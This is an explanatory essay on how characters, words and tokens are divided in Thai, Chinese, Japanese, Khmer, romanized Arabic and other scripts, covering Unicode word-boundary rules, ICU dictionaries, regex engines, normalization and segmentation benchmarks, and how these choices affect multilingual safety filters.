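# Text Units, Writing Systems and Multilingual Safety Filters

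## Characters, words, tokens and the filters built on them

A safety filter labels or blocks harmful text going into or out of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Every filter first divides the text into text units, which may be characters, words, or tokens, the fragments on which language models run. English writers put spaces between words, which makes the division look easy, but Thai, Khmer, Chinese and Japanese writers do not. Many people also type their language in a second script, such as Arabic in Latin letters. Filters sometimes miss harmful text in all these forms, and one suspected reason is that they depend on units that the writing does not mark.

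### One sentence in several units

Take the Thai sentence นักเรียนไปโรงเรียน, pronounced roughly *nakrian pai rongrian*, which means "the student goes to school". A computer stores it as a row of code points, the numbered entries of the Unicode standard. There are 18 of them:

น ◌ั ก เ ร ◌ี ย น ไ ป โ ร ง เ ร ◌ี ย น

The dotted circles stand in for consonants. Thai is an abugida, a script that writes most vowels as signs attached to consonants. Three of the 18 code points are vowel signs written above the letter before them. The English sentence has 26 code points, four of them spaces.

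A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as one character, and it may consist of several code points. The Unicode Consortium (2026), which maintains the standard, gives the example of a "g" with two dots above it, which is stored as two code points. In the Thai sentence, each raised vowel sign joins the consonant beneath it, so the 18 code points form 15 clusters. The English sentence has 26 by either count.

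Counting the words is harder. An unsigned web reference, *Thai Tokeniser*, shows two common programs cutting this sentence into three words: นักเรียน (student), ไป (go) and โรงเรียน (school). Other counts are just as defensible. *The Annotation Guideline of LST20 Corpus* (Boonkwan, Luantangsrisuk and colleagues, 2020), which sets the rules for a large collection of Thai news, separates every prefix from its stem. นัก is a prefix that forms nouns for people who do something, so "student" becomes two words and the sentence has four. *khammoon* (Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues, 2026) cuts Thai into its smallest meaningful parts and divides "school" into โรง (hall) and เรียน (study). It splits a string whenever another word can replace one of its parts. By that test "student" would seem to split too, which brings the count to five.

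### How a tokenizer learns its pieces

Language models take tokens as input, and a token is often smaller than a word. The simplest possible token is a single character. The tutorial *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) starts there, with a sample text that contains 65 different characters. Each character gets a number, and the first 1,000 characters become 1,000 tokens. Long sequences cost a model time and memory, so developers mostly use subword tokens, which a program learns from a sample of text before the model itself begins training. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, runs like this:

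1. Turn the text into bytes, the basic values in which computers store it. An English letter takes one byte and a Thai code point takes three.
2. Cut the text into chunks by a fixed rule, the pre-tokenizer.
3. Count every pair of neighbouring pieces inside the chunks and join the most frequent pair into a new piece.
4. Repeat step 3 until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 entries or more.

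The program then cuts new text in the same way and applies the same joins in the order it learned them. In a sample that is mostly English, "the" becomes a token early because it is so frequent. A Thai word becomes a token only if the sample contains enough Thai. Single bytes stay in the vocabulary, so it can represent any text in any script.

The second step does more than it seems to. No join crosses a cut, and a text can therefore never have fewer tokens than it has chunks. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, prove this and draw the consequence that no amount of training text can push the count lower. Their paper concerns a rule that OpenAI introduced with GPT-2 in 2019 and that many later tokenizers copied, under which a word is an unbroken run of letters. Unicode classes the raised Thai vowel signs as marks and not as letters, so the rule cuts on both sides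 of each one. The Thai sentence comes out as seven chunks:

น | ◌ั | กเร | ◌ี | ยนไปโรงเร | ◌ี | ยน

None of these is a word. The English sentence comes out as five chunks, one for each word.

Newer rules, including GPT-4o's, count marks as part of a word, so they treat the whole Thai sentence as one chunk. This removes the false cuts but adds none at the real word boundaries. Without spaces between words, a learned token can contain the end of one word and the start of the next. For Chinese, *LATTE-WordSeg-Lite* (Chay-intr, Viriyayudhakorn and Theeramunkong, 2026) cites earlier findings that up to a quarter of word boundaries fall inside a token. Tokens can also split what the reader sees as a single character. In the tokenizer of *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a language model built for Tamil, 14.3% of the boundaries between Tamil tokens fall inside a grapheme cluster. The developers did not measure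 how those splits affect the model.

| Unit | นักเรียนไปโรงเรียน | the student goes to school |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 54 | 26 |
| Code points | 18 | 26 |
| Grapheme clusters | 15 | 26 |
| Words | 3 to 5, by convention | 5 |
| Chunks, letters-only rule | 7 | 5 |
| Chunks, marks counted with letters | 1 | 5 |
| Possible tokens, letters-only rule | 7 to 54 | 5 to 26 |

A sentence's position in the last row's range depends on the tokenizer. Common English words tend to be at the bottom of the range. When the software developer Simon Willison ran GPT-2's tokenizer on "The dog eats the apples", he got five tokens, while three Japanese characters took two tokens each. A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it produces per word.

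### What writing systems mark

*Approaches to line breaking*, an overview from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), sorts writing systems by whether they separate words, syllables or nothing. English, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and modern Korean put spaces between words. Vietnamese puts them between syllables. *Học sinh đến trường* ("the student goes to school") has four syllables but only three words, because *học sinh* is a single word meaning "student". A program that splits text at spaces would wrongly count four words without reporting an error. Tibetan also separates syllables, but with a small raised dot instead of a space, so the two-syllable word for "school", སློབ་གྲྭ, has a dot in the middle.

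Thai, Lao, Khmer, Burmese, Chinese and Japanese use unsegmented scripts, which do not mark where words begin and end. The Chinese version of the sentence, 学生去学校, has five characters and three words (学生, 去, 学校), with no spaces between them. Thai, Lao and Khmer do use spaces, but to separate phrases.

Some writing systems don't fit these categories neatly. Amharic writers may separate words with a space or a traditional mark that resembles a colon. Older Korean texts can run without spaces. Khmer is the awkward case for a filter, because some standard Khmer keyboards produce an invisible character, the zero-width space, when the typist presses the space bar. Two Khmer texts can look identical on screen even though only one marks the boundaries between words. Typists cannot see zero-width spaces, and W3C warns that these characters end up in the wrong place or appear twice.

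When a writing system doesn't mark where words begin and end, a program has to find the boundaries itself. This is called segmentation, and programs do it with rules, a dictionary, or a trained model.

### Second scripts and mixed languages

Transliteration means writing a language in another script while keeping its words. *Nakrian pai rongrian* is a transliteration of the Thai sentence, and also a romanization because it uses Latin letters. The romanization adds spaces between words, which the original lacks, so an experiment that compares a filter's results on the two sentences changes both the script and the marking of word boundaries.

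Romanization is an ordinary habit in much of the world. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers about Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters and numerals. Arabizi arose when phones handled Arabic script badly, and people kept using it after that problem was solved. The most frequent comment from respondents was that Arabizi harms people's command of Arabic and their cultural identity (15 comments). The most common points in its favour were faster typing (13) and not having to change keyboards when mixing languages (11). More respondents said their use had decreased than said it had increased. Recruitment was largely through social media and research mailing lists, so the survey shows that the habit persists but cannot measure how common it is.

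Arabizi has no fixed spelling. *7abibi*, *7bibi* and *7abebe* all mean "my love", with the 7 standing for an Arabic consonant that the Latin alphabet lacks. An earlier study cited by Keleg and colleagues found 69 spellings of "God willing" in one collection of Algerian comments. A single spelling can also represent different words, as with *matar*, which may be "airport" or "rain". A list of forbidden words would need every variant of each entry, and some of those variants would also spell innocent words.

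Code-mixing is the use of words from two or more languages in one message. *Kal meeting hai* ("there is a meeting tomorrow") puts an English noun into a Hindi sentence, all in Latin letters. Mixed-script text combines scripts, but not necessarily languages. The Japanese ホテルに行く ("go to the hotel") uses three scripts and is plain Japanese. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026), a paper on speeding up tokenizer training, gives a more typical web example, 德国HYDAC电磁球阀, the product name of a German solenoid valve with its Latin brand name between Chinese characters. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) provides a rough measure of script mixing in Thai. Its experiments restricted tokenizers to Thai script, which for most of them removed 3.5–6.6% of the tokens in Thai text, because Thai writers use Latin names, web addresses and English words.

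Any of these forms can also disguise a harmful phrase, since a filter that detects the phrase in one spelling may miss it in another. The text alone seldom shows whether the writer chose a form to evade the filter or simply writes that way, and a filter that flagged every romanized message would mostly flag ordinary conversation.

### Four safeguards and the units they need

The oldest safeguard is the word list, which blocks text that contains an entry. How it fails depends on how it searches. Suppose the list contains the harmless word บอก, "to tell". Sirichotedumrong and colleagues note that the string รอบอก can be read as รอ|บอก, "wait to tell", or รอบ|อก, "chest measurement". A list that compares code points finds บอก in both, so it also flags "chest measurement". A list that compares whole words relies on a segmenter, and misses บอก in "wait to tell" if the segmenter splits the string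 as รอบ|อก. A list that expects a space on either side of a word, as many written for English do, matches neither reading.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then scores new text. Older classifiers count words or short runs of characters. Most current ones are neural networks that take tokens as input.

A guard model is trained to judge whether a prompt or a reply is harmful, and is separate from the model that answers. It is usually a language model, and it often receives a list of forbidden categories together with the text. Its unit is the token. The fourth safeguard, the answering model's own refusal, also works on tokens but has no separate component. Developers train the answering model to decline harmful requests, and whether it recognizes one depends on what it has learned about the tokens in the request.

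A word list can fail mechanically in Thai because a program must first divide the text into words. Token-based safeguards don't need words, and Chay-intr and colleagues observe that large language models work on Thai without a word segmenter. Byte-level tokens also preserve all of the text. If a guard model that uses them misses a harmful Thai sentence, the whole sentence was in its input, and the failure lies in how the model learned to interpret the tokens. Poorly split tokens may make that learning harder, but this needs separate evidence.

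### Counting misses

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 80, of which 60 are harmful. Its miss rate, the share of harmful messages it labels safe, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 20 out of 900, or about 2%. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that flagged everything would have a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100%.

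Many studies therefore report F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful (60 of 80, or 0.75), and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags (60 of 100, or 0.60):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.67, where a perfect filter would score 1. F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless texts in the test set, so scores from different test sets are hard to compare.

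Researchers score segmentation with the same formula. If the four-word division of the Thai sentence is correct and a program produces the three-word one, two of the program's three words match two of the four correct words, for an F1 of 0.57. The same output has an F1 of 0.80 when scored by word boundaries, because both of the program's boundaries are right and it misses one of the three correct ones. Chay-intr and colleagues show a similar gap on a longer Thai line, 82.4 by words and 92.3 by boundaries on a scale of 100, so a segmentation score should be reported with its unit.

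The usual measure for refusals is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a study counts as having got past refusal. Some studies count every reply that is not a refusal, while others count only replies that would help someone do harm. If a model answers a romanized request with confused nonsense, the attack counts as a success under the first definition but not the second. This difference matters most in languages the model writes badly, which are often the ones being tested.

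### Units or scarce data

Khmer, Lao and Burmese writers do not mark the boundaries between words. Developers also have far less text in these languages than in English, and even less text labeled for harm. If a filter misses more harmful text in Khmer than in English, there are two possible explanations. Dividing the text into units may break up harmful words so that the filter never learns to recognize them. Alternatively, developers may have trained the filter on too little Khmer, in which case it would miss as much even with perfect divisions.

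Some cases can help separate the effect of unspaced writing from that of scarce training text. Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces between words but have plenty of text, so scarcity would be an unlikely explanation for a high miss rate there. Romanized Thai has spaces between words but little training text.

A cleaner approach is to vary one cause and hold the other fixed. Regmi and colleagues came to it by accident. Their tokenizer used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word, so they assumed the training data had too little Nepali and added more, but the number did not change. They then trained tokenizers on samples that ranged from 5% to 95% Nepali. Tokens per word varied by only 1.7% under the letters-only rule, but by 33.9% when marks counted as part of words. The letters-only rule therefore caused a fault that more Nepali data could not repair.

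However, a higher number of tokens per word doesn't necessarily mean that a guard model misses more harm. Given enough examples, it might learn a harmful word from four pieces as well as from one. Bad splits and scarce training text may also make each other worse. When Regmi and colleagues trained small language models that differed only in their tokenizer, the one with the repaired rule was 4.43% better at predicting unseen Nepali for the same amount of computation, which suggests that models learn less from scarce text when words are split badly. If the same holds for detecting harm, both explanations are partly right, and researchers still need to measure how much of the missed harm a filter catches when a developer changes only the units. Such a change would clearly help a word list that looks for spaces a lot, but its benefit for a guard model is much less obvious.

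## What the Unicode rules say about word boundaries, and where they stop

Annex 29 of the Unicode Standard gives rules for dividing text into characters, words and sentences. Software uses them when someone double-clicks to select a word or ticks "whole word" in a search box. A filter that matches whole words from a list does the same job as that search. The annex therefore shows in which languages a program can find word boundaries by rule, and what a programmer gets for the others.

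### The default rules

The annex has about two dozen rules for words. Software applies them in order at each position in the text, and the first rule that fits decides whether a boundary falls there. In simplified form, these matter most here:

1. Keep a combining mark, such as an accent or a raised vowel sign, with the character before it.
2. Do not break between two letters.
3. Do not break at an apostrophe or full stop inside a word or number (*can't*, *32.3*).
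4. Keep a run of katakana, the Japanese script for loanwords, together.
5. Otherwise, break.

These rules suit English, and they also suit Hindi, whose vowel signs stay with their consonants under rule 1. For Thai, everything depends on what counts as a letter in rule 2. The definition starts with all alphabetic characters but leaves out Chinese characters, hiragana (the other Japanese syllabic script) and a class called Complex_Context, which covers Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese. Since no rule holds two Thai letters together, rule 5 puts a boundary between them. The sentence from the first section, "the student goes to school", comes out as 15 pieces, one for each grapheme cluster:

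นั | ก | เ | รี | ย | น | ไ | ป | โ | ร | ง | เ | รี | ย | น

The rules split the Chinese version into five single characters. They divide the Japanese phrase for "go to the hotel" into ホテル | に | 行 | く, which keeps "hotel" whole but splits the verb 行く.

Some secondary accounts misstate the default rules in the current annex, which the Unicode Consortium published in September 2026. NLP Citations' *ICU Tokeniser* implies that a run of Thai stays whole unless a dictionary divides it, but the default rules do divide it. UnicodeFYI's *Word Boundary* lists no default breaks between Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, which is right for Korean letters and katakana but wrong for Chinese characters and hiragana. These errors matter for a filter because a whole-word search misses nearly everything in an undivided run and accepts nearly anything in a run with boundaries everywhere.

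Neither outcome divides the text into words, and the Consortium does not claim that its default does. The 2026 annex says that reliable boundaries in "languages such as Thai, Lao, Chinese, or Japanese" require dictionary lookup or some other mechanism. An older draft, the Unicode Consortium's *UAX #29* (2022), said more bluntly that a good implementation for Thai, Lao, Khmer or Burmese should not depend on the default. Ishida (2008), reviewing the annex for W3C, had asked the editors to add Khmer and Burmese to the list or make clear that it was incomplete. The 2026 sentence still names neither language, though "such as" implies that the list is incomplete.

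The Consortium calls adjusting the default to a language "tailoring". Tibetan needs it too. Rule 2 keeps Tibetan letters together, but the dot between syllables does not count as part of a word, so the default splits སློབ་གྲྭ ("school") at its dot. The Unicode Consortium (2025) lists the dot among the characters that a programmer may choose to treat as part of a word. That would keep "school" whole, but it would also join all the syllables between one space or punctuation mark and the next, because Tibetan writers put the same dot between words.

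### How the ICU library picks words

ICU (International Components for Unicode) is a free library that puts the annex into practice and adds dictionaries. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, keeps a copy in its own code. In the source code from Unicode, the program takes each unbroken run of Thai, Lao, Khmer or Burmese and looks it up in a dictionary for that language. The steps are the same for all four:

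1. List every dictionary word that begins at the current position.
2. If there is only one, accept it.
3. If there are several, try the longest first. Accept the first candidate that two more dictionary words can follow, or fewer if they reach the end of the run.
4. If no candidate gets that far, accept the shortest one with a dictionary word after it. If none has one, accept the longest.
5. Move to the end of the accepted word and start again.

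Suppose the dictionary contains the ordinary words of the Thai sentence. At the first letter, both นัก (the prefix) and นักเรียน ("student") fit. ICU tries "student", finds ไป ("go") after it and a third word after that, and stops searching. It then accepts "go" and chooses โรงเรียน ("school") over โรง ("hall") because "school" reaches the end of the text. This produces the three-word division.

The method does not use meaning to place boundaries. The string รอบอก, from the first section, can mean either "wait to tell" (รอ + บอก) or "chest measurement" (รอบ + อก). When the string stands alone, ICU always splits it the second way, because it tries the longer รอบ before รอ and finds อก after it. If the dictionary lists the whole string as one entry, ICU leaves it unsplit. Either way, a whole-word search for บอก ("to tell") finds nothing.

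When no dictionary word begins at the current position, ICU skips ahead to where one does and keeps the skipped characters as one piece. If the word just before them has only one or two code points, ICU usually attaches the skipped characters to that word. The Thai word for "go" has two code points, so if the student goes to a town that is missing from the dictionary, the town's name can end up in the same piece as "go", and a whole-word search for the town fails. ICU may also stop skipping too soon, because a short dictionary word can occur by chance inside a longer unknown one. General dictionaries tend to lack slang and new insults, so a filter's own entries are at particular risk of these errors unless somebody also adds them to the dictionary.

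ICU does not divide a Thai run of four code points or fewer, so ไปดู ("go and look") stays whole even though both of its words are common.

Chinese and Japanese get a different treatment. Every dictionary word has a cost, which is higher for rarer words, and ICU looks for the division with the lowest total. If *best(i)* is the lowest cost of dividing the first *i* characters, then

*best(i)* = the minimum, over all words *w* that end at *i*, of *best(i* − length of *w)* + *cost(w)*

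A character with no dictionary entry can still be treated as a word by itself, at the maximum penalty of 255. An unknown Chinese name is therefore usually split into single characters, while an unknown Thai name usually stays in one chunk. Katakana is again the exception, because ICU considers a whole run of up to 19 characters as a possible word, which helps with new loanwords.

Products that use ICU can divide the same text differently. An old manual page, Elastic's *ICU Tokenizer*, describes a search tool built on ICU that uses dictionaries for Thai and Lao but divides Burmese and Khmer into syllables. ICU4X, a newer library from the organisation behind ICU, replaces the Southeast Asian dictionaries with a small neural network by default and keeps a dictionary for Chinese and Japanese, according to Unicode's *icu4x::WordSegmenter*. The network takes up less space than the full dictionary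 but takes more computation to run, according to docs.rs' *Struct icu::segmenter::WordSegmenter*. Benchmarks are needed to measure how often any of these methods agrees with a human reader.

### Searching for "school"

The table numbers the code points of the Thai sentence and groups them by their smallest meaningful parts:

| Code points | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | น ◌ั ก | prefix for a person who does something |
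| 4–8 | เ ร ◌ี ย น | study |
| 9–10 | ไ ป | go |
| 11–13 | โ ร ง | hall |
| 14–18 | เ ร ◌ี ย น | study |

A bare substring search compares code points and ignores boundaries. A search for โรงเรียน ("school") finds it at 11–18. A search for เรียน ("study") finds it at 4–8, inside "student", and at 14–18, inside "school". If the list is meant to catch only the verb "to study", both are false matches, though mild ones, because the verb is part of both nouns. But in "chest measurement", the letters of "to tell" appear only by coincidence.

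The usual remedy in English is a whole-word pattern. Most programming languages have regular expressions, a notation for text patterns in which \b stands for the edge of a word. An edge is any place where a word character meets something else, so the result depends on which characters an engine counts as word characters. Common engines differ:

- JavaScript counts only unaccented Latin letters, digits and the underscore. The documentation of *unicode-default-word-boundary*, a package that brings the annex's rules to JavaScript, gives this as a reason to use it. Since no Thai character qualifies, the sentence has no edges at all, and adding spaces between the words would not create any.
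- Python's standard engine counts the letters and digits of every script but leaves out combining marks. It cuts the sentence into the same seven chunks as GPT-2's letters-only rule.
- Perl and Rust also count the marks, so the whole sentence is one word.

All three miss "school", because none of them puts an edge between "go" and the letter after it.

| Search method | Pieces | "School" | "Study" |
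|---|---|---|---|
| Bare substring | none needed | found | found twice |
| Whole word, JavaScript \b | no edges | missed | not found |
| Whole word, Python \b | 7 | missed | not found |
| Whole word, Perl or Rust \b | 1 | missed | not found |
| Whole word, Annex 29 default | 15 | found | found twice |
| Whole word, ICU dictionary | 3 | found | not found |

The annex's default does no better than a bare substring search on this sentence, since every cluster has a boundary on both sides. Only the dictionary gives the result a person searching for whole words would expect, and only because someone decided that "school" is one word. If the dictionary divided it into "hall" and "study", a search for "school" would still succeed, but a search for "study" would match the second half of the word.

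Python's treatment of marks also causes errors in languages that use spaces. The Hindi word पानी (*pani*, "water") ends in a vowel sign, which Python does not count as a word character. Python therefore places no word boundary between the sign and a following space, and a whole-word search for पानी misses it even in a correctly spaced sentence. Python does place a boundary before the sign, so a whole-word search for पान (*paan*, "betel leaf") wrongly matches the first part of पानी. The annex's default rules handle both cases correctly. Adding spaces or Hindi data would not fix these errors, because they come from how the engine defines a word character.

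All these results follow from definitions, so they show that a certain kind of filter must fail on a certain kind of text, but not how often real filters fail. That depends on which engine a filter runs, how many entries on its list end in a vowel sign, and how often people write those entries without spaces around them. The Consortium does not require software to use the default boundaries, so what companies have installed can't be inferred from the annex either.

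### Zero-width characters

Three of Unicode's zero-width characters are ordinary parts of some writing systems, and the default word-boundary rules treat them differently.

The zero-width space, which many Khmer typists use between words, always creates a boundary, because the annex excludes it from the invisible characters that software should ignore. If these spaces are in the right places, software can split Khmer text into words without a dictionary, but a misplaced space creates a false boundary that readers cannot see.

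The zero-width non-joiner keeps two neighbouring letters from connecting. Persian writers use it before certain endings, as in کتاب‌ها (*ketab-ha*, "books"), where it visually separates the plural ending from "book" without a full space. Many people type a normal space instead, or nothing, so the same word occurs in three spellings. Under the annex's rules, the non-joiner does not make a boundary, so a whole-word search for "book" finds the version with a space and misses the other two. Python's engine doesn't count the non-joiner as a word character, so it would also find the version with the non-joiner.

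The zero-width joiner, by contrast, indicates that characters should take a connected form. In Sinhala, the *Sri* of Sri Lanka, ශ්‍රී, needs one to display in its usual shape. Writers of Devanagari and other Indic scripts use both the joiner and the non-joiner to choose between forms of a consonant cluster. The Unicode Consortium also describes cases in Bengali, Khmer, Malayalam and Odia where a non-joiner comes between a consonant and the mark after it. Neither character creates a word boundary by itself.

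A filter that compares code points can fail on any of these texts, because a list entry with an invisible character doesn't equal the same word without it. Deleting all invisible characters before the comparison may fix this, but it also removes the only word boundaries that a Khmer text has. A filter that treats an invisible character as a sign of evasion would flag correct Persian and Sinhala.

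### One text, several code-point sequences

The same visible text can have more than one encoding, even without invisible characters. The letter *é* can be one code point, or an *e* followed by a combining accent. Normalization makes such variants identical, and Unicode defines four forms of it. NFD splits characters like *é* into a letter and an accent, and NFC combines them into one code point. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace compatibility characters, which are mostly variants that Unicode took over from older encodings. For example, NFKC changes the half-width ﾎﾃﾙ to the ordinary ホテル ("hotel"), while NFC leaves it unchanged.

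The Consortium defines its word boundaries on text in NFD but wrote the rules so that all equivalent spellings get the same boundaries. Normalization therefore doesn't supply missing word boundaries, but it does help when comparing a piece of text with a list entry. ICU applies NFKC itself before it looks up Chinese or Japanese words.

Some texts that look identical remain different in all four normalization forms. The Thai word น้ำ ("water") ends in a vowel sign, ำ, that has a single code point but looks like two signs, a small circle and a long stroke. Someone can also type those two signs separately, with the tone mark after the circle. Most fonts display both versions alike. NFKC splits the vowel sign but leaves the tone mark before the circle, so the two sequences still don't match. Malayalam has a similar problem with some word-final consonants, which older texts spell with a joiner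 and newer ones with a dedicated code point.

Burmese text is harder to normalize. Zawgyi, a font that was widespread in Myanmar before the country officially switched to Unicode in 2019, gives many Burmese code points different meanings than Unicode does. No normalization form converts Zawgyi text, because its code points are valid Unicode that spells something else. A program has to guess which system the writer used and then convert any Zawgyi text to Unicode.

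Advice that seems sensible for Latin text can also fail for other scripts. The Unicode Consortium's 2022 draft suggested that, where security matters, a personal name should be converted to NFC and then checked to make sure NFKC would not change it further. NFKC changes the vowel in the Thai word for "water" and that vowel's Lao counterpart, so this test would reject every Thai or Lao name that contains one of them. Whether normalization catches more harmful text in practice has to be judged from the trials of repairs.

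### Look-alikes and mixed scripts

Normalization does not merge characters that only look alike. Latin *a* and Cyrillic *а* have separate code points, and all four normalization forms keep them distinct. Unicode Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, covers these lookalikes. Its main purpose is to protect identifiers such as user names and web addresses, where one misleading letter can send a person to the wrong site.

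The standard includes a table that maps characters that look alike to the same prototype. To compare two strings, a program converts each one to NFD, removes the invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with its prototype and converts the result to NFD again. This produces a skeleton for each string, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. The English word *cope* and the Cyrillic string *соре* have the same skeleton.

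Skeletons are meant for comparing names and are a poor substitute for the text itself. The table replaces *m* with *rn* because the two look alike in many fonts, so *modem* and *modern* have the same skeleton. Matching a word list by skeleton would treat the two words as the same, even in ordinary English text that nobody had tried to disguise.

A second check detects mixed scripts. Each character has a set of scripts in which people use it, and a string counts as mixed if its characters have no script in common. The standard treats Japanese as a single system for this purpose, so ホテルに行く passes despite its three scripts. The romanized Hindi sentence *Kal meeting hai* also passes, since it is all in Latin letters. But 德国HYDAC电磁球阀, the product name from the first section, counts as mixed, and so would a Thai sentence with a Latin brand name in it. To allow for such text, the standard defines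 several levels of strictness. One of the stricter levels accepts Latin letters alongside Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The next, more lenient level also accepts Thai with Latin.

The standard has both checks because the mixed-script check misses *соре*, which is entirely Cyrillic. Neither check detects transliteration. *Nakrian pai rongrian* consists of ordinary Latin letters, contains no invisible characters and resembles no other string. The two versions of the sentence share sounds and meaning but no characters, and the Unicode checks examine only characters. To recognise both versions, a filter needs a transliteration program or a model that has learned the connection.

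### Whether every language has words

A dictionary can handle cases that the default rules don't cover, but its compilers first have to decide what counts as a word. Microsoft's *Text boundaries*, a guide for software developers, notes that conventions and style guides can differ on this even within one language. Some linguists think the problem is not only a matter of convention.

In *The Indeterminacy of Word Segmentation and the Nature of Morphology and Syntax* (2011), Martin Haspelmath argued that no good definition of "word" works across languages. He examined ten criteria, including whether speakers can pause around the unit, whether it can stand alone and whether other material can interrupt it. None was both necessary and sufficient, and no combination matched what linguists write as words. English *the*, for example, hardly ever stands alone as an utterance, yet English writers put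 spaces around it. If Haspelmath is right, no future edition of the annex could contain a universal rule for words.

One reply is that a Thai filter needs only a Thai definition of a word, not a universal one. Haspelmath accepted that linguists can define words separately for each language. In *Defining the Word* (2023), he later proposed criteria for all languages, under which a word is roughly a piece that can stand alone, a clitic (a dependent piece that attaches to many kinds of neighbour, such as the English possessive *'s*), or a root or compound with its affixes. These criteria help linguists compare languages consistently, but they are less useful to a programmer, who would already need to know which pieces of a line of Thai are roots, compounds and affixes.

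The stronger reply seems to be a practical one, that the division doesn't have to be correct as long as the filter divides its list and the incoming message in the same way. If "school" becomes "hall" and "study" in both places, a search for the two pieces in a row still finds it. I think this works in most ordinary cases, but it fails when ICU divides the same word differently in the list and in the message. "To tell" is one piece when it stands alone on the list, but is no longer a separate piece when it follows รอ in a message, because ICU's choice of boundaries depends on the neighbouring letters.

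## How well people and programs agree on words in unspaced text

A segmentation benchmark scores a program by how closely its word divisions match the ones people made in the same text. The score means little if other people would have divided the text differently, so the first question is how well people agree with each other.

### Agreement among readers

The best-known test of agreement on word boundaries used Chinese text. Sproat, Gale and colleagues (1996), in *A Stochastic Finite-State Word-Segmentation Algorithm for Chinese*, gave 100 sentences to six native speakers, three from Taiwan and three from mainland China. The speakers marked every place where they might plausibly pause when reading aloud. For each pair, the researchers treated one speaker's division as correct, calculated the other's precision and recall, and averaged the two. The mean over all 15 pairs was 0.76, and individual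 pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.89. The researchers' program averaged 0.75 against the six speakers, so it differed from the speakers about as much as they differed from one another.

The researchers chose this instruction to avoid pushing the speakers towards a particular division, but pauses are not quite the same as words, so some of the disagreement may come from how people read aloud. The three subjects in *An Iterative Algorithm to Build Chinese Language Models* received no specific instructions, yet they too agreed with one another only about as well as with a program. They differed mostly over compounds, phrases and suffixes. Sproat and colleagues describe a third experiment, by Wu and Fung, in which eight judges divided a text. At least one judge agreed with the program on 90% of the words it had found, but all eight agreed with it on only 30%.

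Detailed rules greatly raise agreement. Sirichotedumrong and colleagues wrote a guideline with 151 worked examples for cutting Thai into its smallest meaningful parts, and three trained annotators applied it independently to 400 passages from each of two collections. The boundary F1 score between pairs of annotators averaged 0.99. That is close to perfect agreement, though it can't be compared directly with the Chinese 0.76 because the languages, units and measures all differ. Even so, all three annotators divided only 60.5% of the passages in one collection identically, because a single different boundary in a passage of about 200 characters counts as a mismatch. They differed most over learned compounds from Pali and Sanskrit, everyday compounds such as หัวเราะ ("laugh"), names, and abbreviations.

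The person who adds a term to a filter's word list probably has no guideline for dividing text into words. The segmenter follows the rules behind its dictionary or training text, and those rules vary.

### One phrase, four standards

In 2005 SIGHAN, a group of researchers on Chinese language processing, held a competition with four collections of text, each divided by a different standard. He, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Neural Solution for Multi-Criteria Word Segmentation*, show how the four standards treat the phrase "Li Le reaches Benz Inc":

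| Collection | Division | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 李 / 乐 / 到达 / 奔驰 / 公司 | 5 |
| Microsoft Research | 李乐 / 到达 / 奔驰公司 | 3 |
| Academia Sinica, Taiwan | 李樂 / 到達 / 賓士 / 公司 | 4 |
| City University of Hong Kong | 李樂 / 到達 / 平治 / 公司 | 4 |

If a word list contains 奔驰 ("Benz"), a whole-word search finds it under the Peking University standard but not under Microsoft's, where it is part of the word for "Benz Inc". The search also fails in the Taiwan and Hong Kong versions because people there write the brand name with other characters, a mismatch no segmenter can fix.

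Peking University's word segmentation standard derives from a Chinese government standard and Academia Sinica's from a Taiwanese one, while Microsoft used its own (Emerson 2005, *The Second International Chinese Word Segmentation Bakeoff*). *Parsing Through Boundaries in Chinese Word Segmentation* (2025) compares four schemes, including Peking University's, and finds that one splits the name of a museum of medical humanities into its parts while another keeps it whole.

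Japan's national language institute maintains two definitions of a Japanese word, the short unit and the long unit. *Word Delimitation Issues in UD Japanese* (Omura, Wakasa and Asahara, 2021) illustrates both with a sentence about elementary school textbooks. A short unit contains at most two of the smallest units of the language. "Elementary school", 小学校, has three, so it becomes 小 / 学校 ("small" and "school"), and "textbook", 教科書, becomes 教科 / 書. Long units keep both whole. A whole-word search for "school" finds it inside "elementary school" only if the segmenter produces short units, and a search for "textbook" succeeds only with long ones. The institute's main collection contains about 105 million words when counted in short units and 83 million when counted in long ones.

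Thai annotators disagree in the same way. Chay-intr and colleagues found that *kanthamngan*, "working", is usually one word in VISTEC, a collection of social-media posts. It is two words in ORCHID, which consists of technical papers, and three in BEST, which includes news and novels.

### Scores by language

Chinese segmenters have scored well for a long time. The best F1 for whole words in the 2005 competition was 97.2 out of 100. In 2017, He et al. reached between 95.4 and 97.4 on the competition's four collections, and *Segmenting Natural Language Sentences via Lexical Unit Analysis* (2020) lists scores between about 96 and 98. There is little room for improvement. When Emerson gave a simple dictionary program every word in the test texts, it still scored only 98.2 to 99.1, because some strings can be divided in more than one way. Japanese scores are similar. Omura and colleagues measured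 96.8 for short units and 97.2 for long ones in 2021.

Thai scores look much worse. In November 2026, Chay-intr and colleagues ran twelve systems on seven test sets and scored them all with the same program. Their own system had the highest average word F1, 85.7. DeepCut, a widely used neural network, averaged 84.5, and newmm, the dictionary-based default of the PyThaiNLP library, averaged 70.9.

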